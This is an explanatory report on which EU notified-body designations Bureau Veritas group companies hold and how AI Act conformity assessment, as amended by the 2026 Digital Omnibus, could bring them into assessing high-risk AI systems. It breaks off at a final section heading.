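# Bureau Veritas as an EU notified body and its possible role in AI Act conformity assessment

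## What a notified body does, and which designations Bureau Veritas holds

Bureau Veritas is a French group that tests, inspects and certifies products, buildings, ships and management systems for other organisations. It is based in Courbevoie, near Paris, and its revenue was €1,547 million in the first three months of 2026, according to *A Steady Organic Revenue Growth in the First Quarter 2026* (2026). Several of its companies are notified bodies, which an EU member state has assessed as competent to check certain products before sale and reported to the European Commission. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, relies on notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, so any role Bureau Veritas has under the Act would build on this older system of product law.

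### From legal requirement to CE marking

An EU directive or regulation sets essential requirements for a type of product, and the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether the product meets them. European standards organisations write technical standards to help with this. Such a standard counts as a harmonised standard once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it, and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Manufacturers can assess many products on their own, but for others, usually the more dangerous ones, the law requires a notified body.

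A helmet made by the French climbing-equipment company Petzl went through the whole sequence under the EU regulation on personal protective equipment. Petzl applied two European helmet standards, then Dolomiticert, a notified body in northern Italy, examined the helmet type and issued a numbered certificate. Petzl monitors its own production against that type. In its *Déclaration UE de conformité* (2025), Petzl declares "under its sole responsibility" that the helmet meets the regulation, so it remains responsible for the declaration even though the certificate supports it. Petzl, not Dolomiticert, also affixes the CE marking.

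How much the notified body does depends on the procedure. EU product laws share a set of lettered procedures called modules. In module B, which Dolomiticert used, the body examines a type or a design. In module G it verifies each individual unit, which suits one-off products such as a large pressure vessel. In module H it approves the manufacturer's full quality system and keeps it under surveillance. The output is much the same across sectors. For example, under one procedure in *Directive 2013/53/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), which covers recreational boats, the notified body examines the individual product, carries out any calculations and tests it needs, and issues a certificate with a report. It must keep copies available to national authorities for ten years.

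The CE marking indicates conformity with the essential requirements, but it also appears on products that only their manufacturer has assessed. People often think it means more than it does. For example, the Belgian economy ministry, FPS Economy, overstates its meaning by telling consumers that a CE-marked product has been certified by a competent body.

### Who appoints, pays and supervises these bodies

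Each member state has a notifying authority, which assesses and designates candidates, then monitors them. A state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. The state then notifies the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission enters the body in NANDO, its public database, with an identification number and the tasks it may perform. According to the European Commission's *Notified bodies*, these bodies may work anywhere inside or outside the EU, and manufacturers may pick any body with the right designation, which is why a French helmet could have an Italian certificate.

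The manufacturer is the client and pays the fee. This creates an obvious tension, since the body earns its living from companies whose products it may have to refuse, and those companies choose whom to hire. The Commission's answer is a set of general duties, among them independence, impartiality, confidentiality, qualified staff and liability insurance. National designations turn these into concrete conditions. Ministère de la transition écologique's *Arrêté du 28 mars 2023 portant habilitation d’un organisme* (2023) designated the group company Bureau Veritas Services for pressure equipment and simple pressure vessels, and attached twenty numbered conditions. The company must:

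- tell manufacturers clearly what its work will cost;
- keep its work as a designated body entirely separate from any consulting, testing or inspection it does for other purposes;
- carry out the evaluation and issue the certificates itself, even where it subcontracts part of the work with the client's consent;
- inform other notified bodies of the type-examination certificates and quality-system approvals it has refused, withdrawn or suspended;
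- send the ministry an annual report and submit to inspections.

The duty to share refusals matters most for the payment problem because it makes it harder for a manufacturer to quietly take a rejected product to a more lenient body. If a body commits a serious breach, the ministry can suspend, restrict or withdraw its designation without compensation, and can limit the sanction to the office responsible.

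French authorities carry out such checks on Bureau Veritas companies. The maritime administration audited the group's marine company in February 2019 and May 2021, according to Direction des affaires maritimes' *Contrôle de l’habilitation du Bureau Veritas Marine & Offshore* (2021). On 21 July 2026 the nuclear safety authority, ASNR, inspected another group company, Bureau Veritas Exploitation, on its conformity assessment of nuclear pressure equipment. ASNR sent its follow-up letter, *Inspection des organismes habilités pour le contrôle des équipements sous pression nucléaires* (2026), two weeks later.

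### Accreditation and designation

Conformity assessment companies advertise both accreditations and designations, which are easy to confuse. Accreditation is a national accreditation body's attestation that an organisation is competent to perform stated tasks. These bodies include Cofrac in France, Accredia in Italy and ENAC in Spain. Designation is a public authority's decision that one legal entity may act as a notified body under one law, within a stated scope. Only designation allows a company to issue the certificates that EU law requires.

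In most sectors, a body needs accreditation before it can be notified. Cofrac's *INS REF 32* sets out how inspection bodies obtain accreditation for notification under nine EU product laws, from machinery to fertilisers. Bureau Veritas Exploitation holds an accreditation of this kind. Cofrac's *Attestation d'accréditation N° 3-1335 rév. 30* (2023), valid until April 2028, covers the examination of certain machine types and of lifts, along with dozens of purely French inspection tasks. The body must also keep its accreditation. Under the 2023 order, Bureau Veritas Services must report any suspension or withdrawal of its own accreditation to the ministry within one week.

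Accreditation does not always satisfy an authority, which may still want its own evidence. In May 2026, Bureau Veritas Exploitation asked ASNR to renew its authorisation for pressure equipment at nuclear sites, which was due to expire on 30 June. ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DEP-2026-038703* (2026) notes that the company had its Cofrac accreditation and that the environment ministry had just authorised it for equipment outside nuclear sites. But ASNR had scheduled its own evaluation, a check on a sample of the company's work, for October, so it extended the old authorisation to 31 December and deferred the renewal. This was a national authorisation for equipment already in service, so the case is not direct evidence about any EU designation.

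Bureau Veritas Italia's *Accreditamenti, Autorizzazioni e Notifiche* (2026), the company's inventory of its own credentials, lists notifications under ten EU laws. For eight of them, it also lists a matching accreditation from Accredia. For the other two, which cover medical devices, it lists only a general accreditation to certify manufacturers' quality systems. Those two notifications rested mainly on the health ministry's own review.

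### The designations, company by company

Each notified-body designation applies to one legal entity, under one law and for one scope, so "Bureau Veritas is a notified body" is shorthand for several companies with different powers. The group's marketing tends to present the status as belonging to the whole group. For example, Bureau Veritas' *Machinery & Advanced Manufacturing Certification* mentions having decades of knowledge as a "notified body authority".

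Bureau Veritas Italia, notified body number 1370, has the widest range of designations in the group that public documents confirm. Its February 2026 inventory covers medical devices, machinery, lifts, three kinds of pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, railways and construction products. The company may apply twelve conformity procedures to ordinary pressure equipment but only one to lifts, the verification of individual units. In rail, it covers infrastructure, energy, signalling and rolling stock. Its medical-device scope includes software and imaging devices that use ionising radiation, such as X-ray machines, but has no entry for imaging devices that do not, such as ultrasound scanners. The inventory lists no notification under the separate regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices or under the AI Act.

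In France, separate companies hold the designations. Bureau Veritas Services works on pressure equipment under its own accreditation (Cofrac's *Annexe technique N° 3-1352 rév. 11*), and an earlier ministerial order in the Bulletin officiel links it to notification number 0062. The 2023 order ran only until 30 June 2026, so anyone relying on that designation should check NANDO to confirm it was renewed. Bureau Veritas Marine & Offshore, number 2690, approves marine equipment.

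For machinery, Eurogip's *Organismes français notifiés au titre de la directive machines 2006/42/CE modifiée* (2018) lists "Bureau Veritas" under number 2681 without a fuller company name. The machine categories in that list exactly match those in Bureau Veritas Exploitation's accreditation, so Exploitation is probably the holder. The French designation covers only seven groups of mostly woodworking machines, such as circular saws, plus devices for lifting people. The Italian one covers metalworking presses, vehicle lifts, devices for lifting people and logic units for safety functions. A maker of circular saws could therefore use the French company but not the Italian one.

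Bureau Veritas Inspección y Testing, a Spanish company, offers the same type examination for machinery under number 0056, according to Bureau Veritas' *Información pública. Directiva de Máquinas* (2023). The group also owns LCIE Bureau Veritas, which CARA's *LCIE Bureau Veritas* describes as a leading European certifier of electrical and electronic products. Most certification of that kind is commercial and needs no designation, so LCIE's status also has to be checked in NANDO.

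| Company | Country | Number | EU laws covered | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau Veritas Italia | Italy | 1370 | Medical devices (2017/745, and surveillance of old certificates under 93/42/EEC); machinery (2006/42/EC); lifts (2014/33/EU); pressure equipment (2014/68/EU); simple pressure vessels (2014/29/EU); transportable pressure equipment (2010/35/EU); explosive atmospheres (2014/34/EU); rail interoperability (2016/797); construction products (305/2011) | Bureau Veritas Italia, February 2026 |
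| Bureau Veritas Services | France | 0062 | Pressure equipment (2014/68/EU); simple pressure vessels (2014/29/EU) | Ministère de la transition écologique, March 2023; term ended 30 June 2026, renewal unconfirmed |
| Bureau Veritas Exploitation (probable holder) | France | 2681 | Machinery (2006/42/EC) | Eurogip, May 2018 |
| Bureau Veritas Marine & Offshore | France | 2690 | Marine equipment (2014/90/EU) | Direction des affaires maritimes, July 2021 |
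| Bureau Veritas Inspección y Testing | Spain | 0056 | Machinery (2006/42/EC) | Bureau Veritas, September 2023 |

Only the Italian entry is recent. The others establish that a designation existed on the date given, and scopes change.

Bureau Veritas UK Limited has number 0041 but does not belong in the same list. *Bureau Veritas UK Limited* (2024), from the UK's product-safety office (OPSS), records the company as an approved body under British law and a notified body for Northern Ireland, where EU product rules still apply. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) likewise ties its notified-body work on lifts and machinery to the Northern Ireland market. According to Bureau Veritas UK's *Pressure conformity assessments*, the company uses the accreditation of the French Bureau Veritas Services when it offers work under the EU's pressure equipment law.

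### How the Italian company obtained its medical-device designation

The best-documented case of a Bureau Veritas company gaining a new designation is that of Bureau Veritas Italia, for medical devices. The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017 to replace older directives, and the new rules applied from 26 May 2021, a year later than planned. Bureau Veritas Italia was already a notified body under the old directive, but it had to qualify again under the Regulation.

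According to Bureau Veritas (2022), the Italian health ministry reviewed the company, and an EU-level group of medical-device authorities gave its approval. The ministry submitted the designation to the Commission on 4 July 2022, and it was published after 28 days. On 3 August 2022, Bureau Veritas Italia became the EU's 32nd notified body under the Regulation.

The month between submission and effect was only the end of the procedure. The review came before it, and the company has not published the date of its application. From 26 May 2021, Bureau Veritas Italia could no longer issue new certificates under the old directive and could only monitor those it had already issued. It gained the power to issue certificates under the new Regulation more than fourteen months later, so in the meantime an experienced notified body could issue no new medical-device certificates under either law.

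### Two newer laws

Machinery will go through the same change on 20 January 2027, when the new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive. The Regulation updates the requirements for the safety of control systems and adds protection against the corruption of data and software. Cofrac's *Note d’information pour l’accréditation Règlement machines* covers accreditation for it separately. In April 2025, TÜV Rheinland's *New Machinery Regulation* announced that the German group, a competitor of Bureau Veritas, had been recognised as a notified body. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *Prepare for the EU Machinery Regulation* says that the group's status under the old Directive "will be further extended" to the new Regulation, but doesn't name the company concerned or give a date. The Italian inventory of February 2026 still listed only the Directive.

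The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Its rules on notified bodies began to apply on 11 June 2026, but cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, reported in *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies Started to* (2026) that no body had yet been designated. In *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Compliance*, Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity offers training, product classification, gap assessments and help with closing the gaps, but does not present itself as a notified body. Any company may sell this kind of advisory work without a designation. If a Bureau Veritas company later sought one, it would have to show that it keeps such advice separate from its assessments, as the French ministry already requires for pressure equipment.

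## When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

Most AI systems will never need assessment by a notified body. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems, and the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can often do that assessment itself. Article 43 sets the procedure, which depends mainly on whether a system is high-risk because its use appears in Annex III or because it is part of a product already regulated by one of the laws in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, changed several of these rules and postponed their start dates, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

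| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards or common specifications missing or only partly applied | A notified body (for police, immigration and asylum uses, a public authority) | 2 December 2027 |
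| Other Annex III uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a Section A product, such as a lift or a medical device | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

### Biometric systems and the other Annex III uses

Annex III, point 1 covers remote biometric identification (for example, picking out faces in a crowd), the sorting of people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider of these systems may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission adopts when suitable standards are missing. If neither harmonised standards nor common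 specifications exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, the provider must use a notified body.

However, if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, Article 43(1) gives the notified body's role to the market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises products already on sale. Police forces are among the most obvious buyers of remote identification, so commercial assessors probably lose a good part of the biometric work.

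Points 2 to 8 of Annex III cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. For these uses, the provider follows the internal control procedure, checking its own quality management system and technical documentation. A company can therefore sell software that ranks job applicants without any outsider having examined it. Jacobs and colleagues point out that nobody has to audit the quality management system again. A provider may still pay for a voluntary review, but Article 43 gives it no legal role. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these uses by delegated act, which would create far more work for notified bodies than biometrics alone.

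### What the notified body examines

Annex VII sets out the full assessment:

1. **Quality system.** The provider submits the documents describing its quality management system and lists the AI systems it covers. The body checks them against Article 17 of the Act, which covers matters such as design control, testing, data management and monitoring after sale.
2. **Technical documentation.** The body examines the file on the individual AI system to see whether it meets the Act's requirements.
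3. **Access to data.** Where its task requires it, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, if appropriate through a remote connection.
4. **Further tests.** The body can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. **Access to the model.** The body can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, but only with a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Trade-secret law continues to apply.
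6. **Decision.** The body issues a certificate or refuses it with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again. A certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in Annex I products.
7. **Surveillance.** The body audits the quality system periodically and may test the AI system again during those audits. The provider must also report planned changes that could affect compliance.

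Jacobs and colleagues compare this to module H1, a version of the full quality-system procedure that adds an examination of the product's design. They argue that AI needs both parts. An assessor can tell little from a single inspection of a system that keeps learning or that nobody can fully predict, so they also have to know how the company handles unexpected behaviour.

### Which standards exist, and an example

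A biometric provider's chance of avoiding a notified body depends on which standards are available, and few are ready. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, announced the first AI Act standard in July. The standard, EN 18286:2026, describes a quality management system for AI providers. CEN-CENELEC already called it harmonised, but it gained that status only on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. EN 18286 appears to be the only harmonised standard for the Act so far. Others, on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, are to follow.

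To choose internal control for a biometric system, a provider needs standards for the requirements on the system itself, such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. EN 18286 does not meet this need because it supports Article 17, which concerns the provider's organisation.

Suppose a company sells a camera system to shops that infers customers' emotions. The Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but a system used on shoppers can be lawful and falls under Annex III, point 1. With no harmonised standard for its accuracy or training data, and no common specifications, the company would have to hire a notified body to assess the system.

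The body would start with the quality system, which would be presumed to meet the matching parts of Article 17 if the company followed EN 18286. It would then examine the technical file and could ask to see the training images. If the company had tested the AI system only on actors with posed expressions, the body could require tests on ordinary shoppers, or run them itself. If the images left out some of the people the AI system was meant to assess, the body could refuse the certificate, and the company would have to retrain the system. However, if the missing standards arrive in time and the company applies them fully, it could lawfully assess the same AI system without a notified body.

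This gives the people who write the standards considerable influence over how often outsiders examine biometric AI. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

### AI inside regulated products

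AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. The omnibus clarified both conditions. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside assessment only for reasons such as its use of the radio spectrum does not meet the second condition.

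Section A of Annex I lists the product laws to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, including those on lifts, toys, medical devices, pressure equipment and radio equipment. For these products, Article 43(3) keeps the product law's procedure and adds the AI requirements to it. The amended article, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also applies much of Annex VII: the quality-system assessment, access to data, further tests, access to the model, the retraining rule and surveillance. If a system falls under both a Section A law and Annex III, the provider follows the product law's procedure, so a medical device that recognises emotions would go through the Medical Device Regulation's procedure.

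Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers assess their own products without a notified body if they have followed harmonised standards. The omnibus preserves this option for products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's high-risk requirements. Those standards are not ready. If they are still missing when the rules start to apply, and no common specifications cover the requirements either, makers of toys with high-risk AI will need a notified body.

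The condition is somewhat circular, as Jacobs and colleagues noticed in the original Act. On a strict reading, a toy built to harmonised standards is not "required" to undergo third-party assessment, so its AI could never be high-risk and the condition would never apply. They concluded that the classification should ignore whether the manufacturer used standards. Recital 20 of the omnibus supports their reading, because it describes makers of products with high-risk AI relying on harmonised standards.

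The checks on data and models almost disappeared from the product route. The Commission's omnibus proposal added the quality-system assessment but removed the references to datasets, further tests and model access. BSI (2026), a certification group with a notified body in the Netherlands, warned that bias and gaps in training data could then go undetected, and asked for the references to be restored. BSI had a commercial interest because it would earn fees from these checks, but Jacobs and colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body made a similar objection. They argued that the original text let some assessors examine an AI system without examining the organisation behind it, and that the proposal would in some cases have let them examine the organisation without examining the system. The adopted text includes both the quality-system assessment and the references BSI asked for.

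A lift safety device illustrates the combined procedure. Suppose the device uses a trained model to detect when the car is moving out of control, and then triggers the brake. It is a safety component because it prevents injuries. Software that only decides which car to send, to shorten waiting times, normally would not be one.

For safety components of lifts, the mapping by Jacobs and colleagues lists three options: type examination with random checks on production, type examination with quality assurance of the finished products, or approval of the full quality system. All three involve a notified body, so a manufacturer could not avoid one by following standards. Under the first option, the body would examine the type as it does today and also check the model against the AI requirements, for example whether the training data covered heavy loads and worn cables. The omnibus would add an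 assessment of the manufacturer's quality system and periodic audits, which this option does not otherwise include.

Bureau Veritas Italia could not do this assessment under its February 2026 scope. That scope covers only one lift procedure, unit verification, which the Lifts Directive allows for complete lifts but not for separate safety components. An existing lift body would also need either a designation under the AI Act or the temporary power that the omnibus gives some notified bodies.

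### Machinery

The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which have to apply by 2 August 2028. Under Recital 42, these acts should reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the relevant ones written for the AI Act.

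A manufacturer that needs an outside assessor for AI-enabled machinery will therefore look for a body designated under the Machinery Regulation. An AI Act designation does not authorize a body to do this work. The Machinery Regulation already requires third-party assessment for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, though Jacobs and colleagues note that the rule does not cover other kinds of AI.

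Some members of the European Parliament wanted to move the other Section A laws to Section B as well. BSI opposed this, arguing that it would fragment the rules and reduce the role of notified bodies. In the end only machinery moved. The laws on rail and marine equipment, two other fields in which Bureau Veritas companies hold designations, were already in Section B.

### Systems under the AI Office

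The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, has exclusive competence over certain AI systems. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some public and financial uses. They also include AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

If such a system is high-risk and Article 43 requires a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies designated under the AI Act, which act on its behalf. Few systems are likely to need this assessment, and most of them will probably be biometric, since the other Annex III uses rely on internal control.

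The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly. Unlike in the usual commercial relationship, the provider does not appoint its own assessor. If the body performs badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately.

The Commission originally proposed only that it "may entrust" this work to notified bodies. BSI asked for a more predictable role, clear criteria for choosing among bodies, and an explanation of how the results would relate to CE marking and ordinary certificates. The adopted article makes the delegation compulsory but contains neither selection criteria nor an explanation of the link to CE marking.

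### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in Annex I products. The omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Recital 40 attributes the change to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The Commission's proposal had linked the start of the obligations to the availability of standards. BSI objected that companies and notified bodies could not plan on that basis, and asked for fixed dates. The final text contains fixed dates, so the obligations will begin even if the standards are late. Late standards would increase demand for notified bodies, since providers of biometric systems would have no standards to justify using internal control.

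Early demand for outside assessment will be lower because a system already on the market before the relevant date needs no new assessment unless its design changes significantly. The provider may keep selling units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

### Does product law catch the risks of AI?

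Jacobs and colleagues argue that the Act relies too heavily on older product laws. Legislators mostly decided which products needed outside assessment before they had considered that those products might contain AI. Adding AI can make a previously harmless product more dangerous, but if the product law does not require an outside assessor, the AI Act does not treat the AI as high-risk.

The article's clearest example is custom-made medical devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs to the highest risk class if a wrong decision could kill the patient. Yet the Medical Device Regulation exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment unless they are implants in that class. AI in custom-made diagnostic software therefore falls outside the high-risk category and its requirements. The article calls this gap probably unintended and urges legislators to close it.

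A second criticism is that many of the procedures were designed to find faults in physical products and can miss problems that develop during use, such as a system becoming more biased as it learns from its own results. This criticism was aimed at the original Act and the Commission's proposal. The omnibus addresses much of it by adding the quality-system assessment and surveillance to the product route.

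The legislature defended its approach in the recitals. According to recital 37, the AI Act already addresses bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. It therefore complements the product laws, and companies can build the AI checks into their existing risk and quality systems. Under recital 20, manufacturers should not lose their existing choice of procedure because high-risk AI is involved.

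This answer is reasonable for products whose AI counts as high-risk, because the Act's requirements apply whichever procedure the manufacturer uses. It does not help with the custom-made diagnostic software, to which those requirements never apply. The omnibus may also increase the reliance on product law, because it requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where AI Act requirements can be limited because a Section A law already gives equivalent protection.

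## What designation under the AI Act would require of Bureau Veritas

A Bureau Veritas company that wants to assess AI systems under the Act needs a designation under the Act. Its existing designations, such as those for medical devices or lifts, can make the application easier and may temporarily allow it to assess AI in some products, but they do not replace the new designation.

### From application to listing

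A company applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 29*. Bureau Veritas therefore cannot make one application for the whole group. Bureau Veritas Italia would apply in Italy and Bureau Veritas Services in France. Bureau Veritas UK Limited could not apply, because a notified body must be a legal entity under the law of a member state.

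The application describes the assessment work, the modules and the types of AI system for which the company claims competence. The company adds any valid documents from its existing designations, and an accreditation certificate if it has one. Accreditation is optional, but a company without it must supply all the evidence the authority needs to check and monitor its compliance.

The authority then assesses the company against Article 31, much of which resembles older product law. The article requires the company to be independent of the AI system's provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The company also needs liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability, and procedures that take account of a provider's size and sector. Neither the company nor its top managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing,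 marketing or using high-risk AI systems. The article also restricts consultancy.

The staffing condition is probably the hardest for a traditional inspection company to meet. The company must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It may use outside experts, but it needs enough in-house expertise to evaluate their work. For example, it could not send every dataset to a university laboratory and sign the laboratory's report without evaluating it.

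Bureau Veritas Italia has some related experience. It is accredited to certify information-security and privacy management systems, and its work on railway risk management refers to a standard for railway software. But its February 2026 inventory lists no AI-specific accreditation, so the authority would probably want other evidence that its staff can examine a trained model.

Confidentiality matters more in AI assessment than in most product testing, because an assessor may see a provider's training data and sometimes the model itself. Bureau Veritas's confidentiality procedures would have to cover its subsidiaries and subcontractors, and the company would have to meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements", which Article 31 does not define.

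If the company passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 30*. If nobody objects, the company may start work as a notified body. If anyone does, the Commission consults the states concerned and the company, then decides whether the authorisation is justified.

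Under Article 35, a notified body has a single identification number even if it works under several laws, so Bureau Veritas Italia would keep 1370. A customer could not tell from the number on an AI certificate whether the company had the right scope, and would still have to check NANDO.

### The authorities in Italy and France

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their notifying authorities, and most missed the deadline. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). Another twelve had taken some steps, such as proposing a law, and six had designated no authority.

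Italy is one of the nine. Law No. 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, makes the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) the notifying authority. The procedures for assessing, designating, notifying and monitoring candidates were less advanced. The Italian government's *Relazione tecnica* (2026) accompanies a draft decree from June 2026 that would make AgID responsible for preparing and running them. It is unclear whether the government has since adopted the decree.

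France had not designated a notifying authority under the AI Act by June 2026. The government proposed extending the work of its existing notifying authorities to AI in a bill of November 2025, which was still awaiting Parliament's approval, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*. For pressure equipment, the authority would presumably be the environment ministry, which designated Bureau Veritas Services in 2023.

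Germany planned something similar for product law. *Notification*, from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the authorities already responsible for each product sector will take on the AI Act tasks unless the legislature decides otherwise. The regulator already designates bodies for radio equipment and would do the same for AI in that equipment.

Using existing notifying authorities avoids creating new ones, but they may lack the expertise. Article 28 of the AI Act requires a notifying authority to have enough competent staff with, where applicable, expertise in information technology, AI and law, including fundamental rights. The people who decide on a notification must also be different from those who assessed the candidate. A ministry team experienced in boilers and pressure vessels may have to recruit before it can judge an AI assessor.

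### Shortcuts for existing notified bodies

The omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made it easier for existing notified bodies to apply. An authority may now use documents from a company's other designations to "support and expedite" the new one, whereas the original Act mentioned only support. For Bureau Veritas Italia, these could include the evidence on impartiality, insurance and internal organisation that Italian ministries have already reviewed. The authority need not find these documents sufficient, and they are unlikely to show much about the company's competence in AI.

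The omnibus also provides for a single application and a unified assessment under both the AI Act and a Section A product law. A body already designated under the product law can use this route when it applies under the AI Act. However, authorities only have to offer it where the product law provides for such a procedure. Recital 17 gives the two medical-device regulations as examples, but with the same condition, so the omnibus does not by itself guarantee a single application for any product.

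Where the single-application route exists, the authority for the product law also acts as notifying authority for it, unless the member state has designated another authority for the AI Act. This could help a French company while the French bill is pending. Italy is more complicated because it has designated AgID. Under Article 29(4), a body must send its single application to the authority for the product law, which for medical devices is the health ministry. The two authorities must cooperate, but the amended articles do not make clear which would make the final decision. Presumably the ministry would receive the file and AgID would decide on the AI Act part.

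The most useful change for a company with several designations is that it has to apply only once, for a single AI Act designation that covers every Section A law under which it is designated. Bureau Veritas Italia's inventory lists the economic development ministry for lifts, explosive atmospheres and pressure equipment, and the health ministry for medical devices. Without this rule, the company might have had to apply separately for AI in each of these four fields.

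### The codes that define a designation

A designation covers only certain types of AI system. The omnibus added Annex XIV, which supplies the codes for describing these types. A candidate uses these codes in its application, and the authority uses them in its notification.

AIP codes identify the product law and run from AIP 0102 to AIP 0112, following the numbering of Annex I, Section A. There is no AIP 0101 because machinery, previously point 1, moved to Section B. AIB codes cover the biometric systems in Annex III: remote identification (0201), biometric categorisation (0202) and emotion recognition (0203). The other Annex III uses have no codes, and the Commission would probably have to add some if it extended the notified-body procedure to them.

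AIH codes describe the technology and apply in combination with an AIP or AIB code. They distinguish:

- symbolic AI, expert systems and systems based on search or optimisation (0101);
- machine learning on structured data (0201), signals and audio (0202), text (0203), or images and video (0204);
- machine-learning systems that learn from their environment (0205);
- generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models (0301);
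- other emerging technologies, including agentic AI (0401).

For example, software that looks for fractures in X-ray images would fall under AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for images. If the manufacturer added a generative model that drafted the radiologist's report, the assessor would probably need AIH 0301 as well. To assess the camera system that infers shoppers' emotions, the assessor would need AIB 0203 and AIH 0204.

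This arrangement will be familiar to Bureau Veritas Italia, whose medical-device scope already combines codes for kinds of device, such as software or respiratory devices, with codes for special features and manufacturing technologies. The new requirement would be to show competence in each AI technology.

The codes also complicate the rule that one designation covers all of a company's Section A laws. An authority could presumably accept Bureau Veritas Italia for structured data and signals but refuse it for generative AI, and that limit would apply to all its products. It is less clear whether the authority could exclude a product law, for example by accepting the company for AI in pressure equipment but not in medical devices. Article 28(8) suggests it could not, but Recital 43 restricts each body to the categories and types of AI system in its designation.

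### What Bureau Veritas Italia's designations would cover

Only four of the ten EU laws in the Italian company's inventory match an AI Act code.

| Existing notification | Place in the AI Act | Code | Current scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts (2014/33/EU) | Annex I, Section A | AIP 0104 | Verification of individual lifts only |
| Explosive atmospheres (2014/34/EU) | Annex I, Section A | AIP 0105 | Six modules; includes safety and control devices |
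| Pressure equipment (2014/68/EU) | Annex I, Section A | AIP 0107 | Twelve procedures |
| Medical devices (2017/745) | Annex I, Section A | AIP 0111 | Includes software and devices controlled by software |
| Machinery (2006/42/EC) | Annex I, Section B | None | Four product groups, including logic units for safety functions |
| Rail interoperability (2016/797) | Annex I, Section B | None | Infrastructure, energy, signalling and rolling stock |
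| Construction products, simple pressure vessels, transportable pressure equipment | Outside Annex I | None | Varies by product |

The tenth law is the old medical-device directive.

Medical devices look like the best opportunity for AI work, because the company already assesses medical software. Its designation for explosive atmospheres could also bring some. For example, a device in a chemical plant might use a trained model to recognise that a motor is overheating and cut the power before the motor ignites a gas. That device has a safety function and might need an assessor with codes AIP 0105 and AIH 0202. The company's narrow scope for lifts would remain an obstacle, because an AI Act designation does not add modules under the Lifts Directive.

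For AI in machinery and rail, the company will instead need the right designation under those products' own laws.

The publicly documented designations of the other group companies provide even less basis for designation under the AI Act. Bureau Veritas Services could use AIP 0107 for pressure equipment if France has renewed the designation that expired in June 2026. The French and Spanish machinery designations and the French marine equipment designation fall under Section B.

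None of these designations provides an AIB code. To assess biometric systems, a Bureau Veritas company would have to show that it understands technologies such as face recognition and can test them. It could reuse general documents from its other designations, but the single application and the temporary power apply only to Section A products.

### The temporary power and the January 2028 deadline

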